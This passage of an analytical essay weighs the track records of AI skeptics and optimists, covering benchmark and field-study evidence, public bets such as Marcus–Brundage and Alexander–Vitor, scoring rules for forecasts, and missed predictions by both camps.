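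Better methods in turn require researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labor. The estimate rises to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work. That is close to the roughly twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report informally.

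The match is weaker support than it looks, because people have overestimated such speedups before and the answer depends heavily on the formula. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast, Cotra's equal weights imply about six times as much labor. Raising labor's weight to 70% reduces that to less than four times as much, while lowering it to 30% increases it to 21 times. The calculation does show that AI can help individual researchers greatly while the company as a whole improves much less.

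### How high scores and small gains can both be true

METR's 2025 trial is compatible with METR's own time-horizon chart, though the trial is often cited as evidence against the chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. The trial's tasks took an average of two hours for developers who knew their projects very well. The chart uses the times of outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's small experiment, so the trial's tasks may have been 10 to 36 hours long on the chart's scale. A model with a one-hour horizon and a typical success curve would complete only 4% to 12% of such tasks alone.

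By the same calculation, a model with the 40-hour horizon reported for the leading models of November 2026 would complete about half to three-quarters of them. So if the chart is right, today's models should help these developers far more than early 2025 models did. A new trial could test this if developers agreed to do some of the work without AI.

If experienced developers still took as long with current agents as without them, skeptics would have strong evidence that the task-horizon chart is a poor guide to real work. If a team saved a lot of time but delivered no more finished work, that would support the narrower view that the obstacles lie elsewhere in the organization. The strongest evidence against the skeptics would be a trial in which developers couldn't withhold tasks from the study, AI cut the time by half or more, and reviewers rated the AI-assisted work as equally good without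 knowing which work had involved AI. Higher code output or more enthusiastic survey responses would not help settle the dispute, because both sides already expect them.

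## Forecasts by skeptics and by their opponents

Because neither benchmarks nor field studies have settled the dispute, each side also cites the other's failed predictions. AI has done some of the things skeptics said it could not do, and dates that optimists set for superhuman AI have passed without it. Skeptics have done well when they predicted that AI would stay unreliable for another year, but badly when they predicted that it would stop improving. Optimists have often predicted technical milestones about a year too early, and their forecasts about jobs have been much further off.

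### How to judge a record

A forecast needs a deadline and a result that other people can check. Marcus predicted that 2024 would bring no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, and he was right. He also predicted only modest lasting adoption by companies. People still argue about that prediction because nobody agreed beforehand on what counted as modest.

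Some predictions can't fail. Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI skeptic who runs a public-relations firm, wrote that OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, and a Reddit user counted the prediction as failed. Luu left it out of *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* because a company that can't cover its costs has to do one or the other.

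Anyone who writes enough will get some predictions embarrassingly wrong, so a critic should choose which predictions to check without regard to how they turned out. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, with no preference for right or wrong ones, and checked them against the original posts. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded forecasts from both camps and found that most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. But Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

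Simple hit rates favor forecasters who predict no change. If AI first does something in the tenth year, a skeptic who says "not this year" every year will be right nine times out of ten despite missing the event itself. Probabilities allow a fairer comparison. Graders can square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so that lower scores are better.

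Aidan McLau, whom Taylor quotes, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025. None did, so McLau's score is 0.36, where lower is better. A skeptic who had said 10% would have scored 0.01. But OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. If both had given the same odds for any AI system in 2026, McLau would have scored 0.16 and the skeptic 0.81. McLau's total over the two years would then be 0.52, better than the skeptic's 0.82.

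It also matters what kind of claim the skeptic made:

- **"No system will do X by date Y."** One success before the deadline refutes this.
- **"This method cannot do X."** A success refutes this only if the system relied on that method alone.
- **"Doing X would not show understanding."** No performance can refute this, because it is a claim about what a performance means. People can only argue about it.

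### A bet about pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter, Vitor, $100 that AI would master image compositionality within three years (Alexander 2025, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). Compositionality is the ability to arrange the parts of a picture as the prompt describes. DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's new image generator, failed when asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such errors. Vitor wrote that "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," meaning roughly as hard as building human-level intelligence (Alexander, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*).

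They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a library, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. According to the data company Surge AI, the AI had to draw at least three of the five correctly, with ten tries at each. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found that the pictures fell short. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also failed in January 2024. ChatGPT 4o succeeded by the June 2025 deadline.

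Alexander won, although his guess of a few months was also wrong. Marcus, who had no part in the bet, granted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had a strong case on the bet's specific terms. But he denied that AI had solved the general problem.

The terms were indeed generous. If tries are independent, a model that gets a prompt right in only one picture out of ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and a 77% chance of passing at least three prompts out of five. Such a model would therefore probably be enough to win the bet. Still, no model met the terms for almost three years, and ordinary product development eventually achieved this without human-level intelligence.

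### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Opponents most often cite the title of Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." Read as a forecast that AI would soon stop improving, it was wrong. In May 2026 Marcus replied that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, which means trying to improve models only by making them larger and training them on more data. He thinks much of the recent progress comes from code interpreters, verification programs and scaffolds. He counts these as symbolic tools and sees their success as support for combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

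On this reading, Marcus made a claim about a method, and current models aren't a clean test of it, because the leading companies also use reinforcement learning and give their models tools. But tools used during a test can't explain most of the progress. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, while the best model of early 2025 scored 8.0%. Marcus could attribute part of that rise to training on problems whose answers a program can check. His claim would be easier to test if he named a result that models without symbolic help will not reach by a certain date.

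### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus has accepted firmer terms elsewhere. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. He wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
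| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. The bet excludes physical tasks, and the AI cannot be ten completely separate systems. A panel chosen by both men will decide the outcome, and it can count a task that AI could do at modest cost even if nobody has tried. The two men roughly define modest as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

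Brundage put up $20,000 against $2,000 from Marcus. Both promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, so if Brundage loses, he gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of his confidence than if he were betting only to make money, in which case he would need to be more than 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

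The bet is still open, with about 13 months to go. Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this forecast correct and thought AI could perhaps pass only the reading task.

AI now looks much closer to completing several tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games faster than most people, and AI systems have written very long proofs in Lean and solved famous open problems in mathematics. However, a mathematician guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for months, and the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery.

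If the judges rejected both the books and the screenplays, Brundage would need all eight of the remaining tasks. Four of those require the AI's work to be almost free of errors: the film summaries, obituaries, legal briefs and code. The proposed threshold for proofs is still a perfect score on 20 papers, even though the rule was softened after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. Marcus could therefore win because models still make occasional mistakes, even if their best work is superhuman.

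### Skeptics' forecasts about disappointing models

GPT-5's release in August 2025 seemed to support the skeptics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "totally screwed up" the release, Fortune (2025) reported, and AI stocks fell soon afterward. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who is not a skeptic, called it "a small step for intelligence" in the subtitle of his post *GPT-5*.

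GPT-5 was disappointing, but it turned out to be poor evidence about the trend. The best 50% time horizon rose from about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. People who had lengthened their timelines because of GPT-5 soon had to shorten them again.

In May 2026, during the alarm over Claude Mythos, Marcus forecast that the model would score "under 20% and perhaps under 10%" on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI can complete a paid freelance project to a client's standard. The best published score at the time was 4.17%.

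The testers have not published a score for Mythos Preview, the model Marcus was writing about. They tested Claude Fable 5, which the newsletter One Useful Thing describes as the first Mythos-class model released to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the same July update. If Mythos Preview is about as capable, Marcus was right to put the figure below 20%, but his more tentative limit of 10% was too low.

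The 15.8% score represents 38 completed projects out of 240, and chance alone could move it by nearly five points either way. The testers had also improved the setup since the first round by adding a second AI agent to criticize the work before delivery and allowing Fable 5 up to $150 per project.

The choice of judge mattered even more. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the humans. For Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rates were 18.8% with the AI judge and 8.33% with the humans. If the AI judge had raised Fable 5's score by similar ratios, the model would have scored between 36% and 46%, and Marcus would have lost on both figures.

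Marcus used his forecast to argue that there was no need to panic, since AI could replace few whole jobs. A score below 20% supports that for now, but it isn't evidence that progress is slow, because the best score had risen about sixfold in less than a year.

### A skeptic who was mostly wrong

Luu reviewed Zitron's forecasts and found a far worse record. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% the next year, to $201 billion, and its profit rose 20%. Zitron also thought Google's goal of 500 million Gemini app users was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini had 750 million users by the deadline.

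These are forecasts about business, but Zitron also wrote in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago." The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to over 37% in 2025, which alone contradicts this. Luu is openly scornful of Zitron, but the company figures are public and Zitron's forecasts missed them by a lot. Luu also objects to Zitron's certainty. A forecaster who treats every prediction as beyond doubt should almost never be wrong, so even one miss is a bad sign.

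*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a much larger review by davegoldblatt, was more favorable to Marcus. Claude and ChatGPT graded 2,218 claims from 474 of his posts against the evidence available in March 2026. They rated him right more often than wrong, and most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault. But a claim that a current model has a certain fault is easier to get right than a forecast, so a total that combines the two is a poor measure of his foresight. The grades may also be wrong in places, since AI models make mistakes.

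### Optimists' missed dates

*AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress, included many numerical forecasts. One was that programming agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. A co-author, Eli Lifland, explained in a comment on wingspan's *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) that "mid-2025" was supposed to mean the end of August. The best score by then was 74.5%. Four other forecasts from Taylor's collection missed in 2025 as well:

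| Forecast | Result at the deadline | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | 74.5% | 95.0% by June 2026 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not in any useful sense | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
| An X user: 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | 37.2% | 74.2% in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk: AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Still uneven, with superhuman mathematics but many failed freelance projects |
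| An X user: the agent Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs within six months | False | Nothing close to this |

The forecasts about coding and exam scores more or less came true about a year late, but the one about jobs didn't. Five examples are too few to prove a pattern, and Amodei's figure counts code, which is a poor measure of productivity. Even so, the examples fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects on society lag far behind AI's capabilities.

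The 95.0% that Digital Applied (2026) lists for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified also needs some caution. OpenAI had found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks. Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones, perhaps partly by remembering the original fixes.

*AI 2027* was nearly right about computer use. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that the best model scored 62% on OSWorld in late September 2025, while the scenario had predicted 65% by the end of August. Within days, a system built on GPT-5 scored 70%.

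*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that progress on the numerical forecasts had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. Most of the descriptive forecasts were on schedule, including the one that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted.

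The authors got 65% by grouping the forecasts by subject before averaging, because 7 of the 15 concern computing power and they didn't want that subject to dominate. A plain average of the individual forecasts gives 75%, and the median is 84%. METR's 80% time horizon has grown at 66% of the pace shown on their original chart, but that chart contained an error, and the growth is 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

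The scenario places the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that jump would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which would shift the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

Their forecasts for the end of 2026 look mixed. They expected an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, but the leading models' 50% horizon is only about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon must be shorter. The scenario also had AI making AI software research 1.9 times as fast by now, which may prove nearly right for one company. METR assessed in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused most of the speed-up. However, METR's measure is somewhat different, and its range was wide.

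In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, a date that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and explains why the author doubted the date. Taylor's longer excerpt adds the ability to use any software that a person doing digital work can use. AI has roughly reached the required level in mathematics, but a model that completes 16% of freelance projects falls well short of the rest of the definition.

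### Forecasts that were too cautious

People who expect fast progress have also underestimated it. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted what the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

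Seven weeks later she wrote that the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had already reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with ten months still to go. Of 19 software engineering tasks rated at over eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it.

The time horizon was about 40 hours in November. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would be around 50 hours at the end of December, twice Cotra's January median and half her March guess. The November figure comes from a new set of tasks, and horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, so 100 hours is possible. But Cotra may have raised her forecast too far in response to a single strong model.

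Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also underestimated progress. In 2025 he expected horizons to double about every 170 days and to reach two work weeks around the start of 2028. In 2026 he wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several new models in a row had been well above his expectations. At the latest doubling rate, the horizon would reach two work weeks in March 2027, about ten months earlier than he had predicted. OpenAI was also too cautious. In a 2025 forecast quoted by Taylor, it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

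A survey avoids much of the selection problem because everyone answers the same questions. Epoch AI analyzed 421 people's forecasts for 2025, made around the start of that year. As a group, they were optimistic about AI's abilities but not its effects. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

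| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
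| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was too high for only one of the five benchmarks. Forecasts of AI's wider effects were further off. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold. They underestimated revenue by almost half, perhaps partly because the survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old. But even the threefold growth that some respondents expected would have raised the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion to only $19 billion. Strong revenue is some evidence against skeptics who doubt that AI is useful, although customers can pay for a product before they know how much it helps them.

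Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them later. So forecasting next year's benchmarks well doesn't show who is right about the next decade. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about future scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter.

### Moving the goalposts

Optimists accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, meaning that a skeptic says AI will never pass some test, AI passes it, and the skeptic names a harder one. In Surge AI's summary of Alexander's version, people keep finding failures that supposedly show a lack of true intelligence, and newer models then stop making those errors. Skeptics reply that the old test was never adequate. Marcus, for example, introduced the article by Quattrociocchi and colleagues by saying that real-world flexibility has historically been central to the idea of artificial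 general intelligence.

Readers can check this reply against what the person said before AI passed the test. Vitor called image compositionality AI-complete and agreed to the five prompts, so the result counts against him. Marcus made no such bet and could consistently say that the prompts were too easy. But he also treats failures at compositionality as evidence against current methods. If a model's failure to draw the raven with the key counts against those methods, its later success must count at least a little in their favor.

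Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that success at eight of their bet's ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so if Brundage wins, Marcus can't fairly say that the tasks were never a good test.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are harder to judge, because the ARC Prize Foundation has replaced the test each time models have come close to solving it. Evaluators have to replace saturated tests, and METR has also replaced its task suites twice. A new test moves the goalposts only if someone uses it to defend a claim that results on the old test had refuted. Chollet's team had not expected GPT-6 Astra to be more efficient than people at the third version's games, but when it was, the team accepted the result as progress and did not use a new test in that way.

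Optimists more often move the date. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he predicted digital superintelligence that year or, failing that, "next year for sure." He also described driverless cars as about a year away nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. Moving the date is easier to defend than changing the test, because the predicted event stays the same and may still happen. But a forecast that always puts the event a year away gives no useful information about when to expect it.

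### What a bad record shows about a new argument

A short record is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of five predictions right, and about the same chance of getting no more than two right. Predictions about AI also tend to fail together. A skeptic who doubted in 2023 that models would soon solve hard problems in mathematics, programming and logic may have made one mistake, about reasoning models, rather than three separate ones.

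A long record of misses is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's intuition, especially when a new forecast rests on the same reasoning as the old ones. Models have repeatedly gotten much better after Zitron wrote that they couldn't, so another such forecast from him deserves little weight. Musk's predicted dates deserve little weight for the same reason. Marcus called his forecast for Mythos a "strong intuition," and readers could reasonably have judged it by his record until a score came out.

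An argument that people can check doesn't depend on its author's record. Marcus was right that METR's headline figure uses a success rate of only 50%, regardless of how his forecast of a wall turned out. Naam's comparison of METR's chart with real work depends on OpenAI's figures and his assumptions about them. One skeptic's mistakes also don't discredit another skeptic. Zitron's mistake about Gemini's users has no bearing on whether a project's maintainers would accept code written by AI, and it is still a mistake even though the optimists' forecast dates were also wrong.
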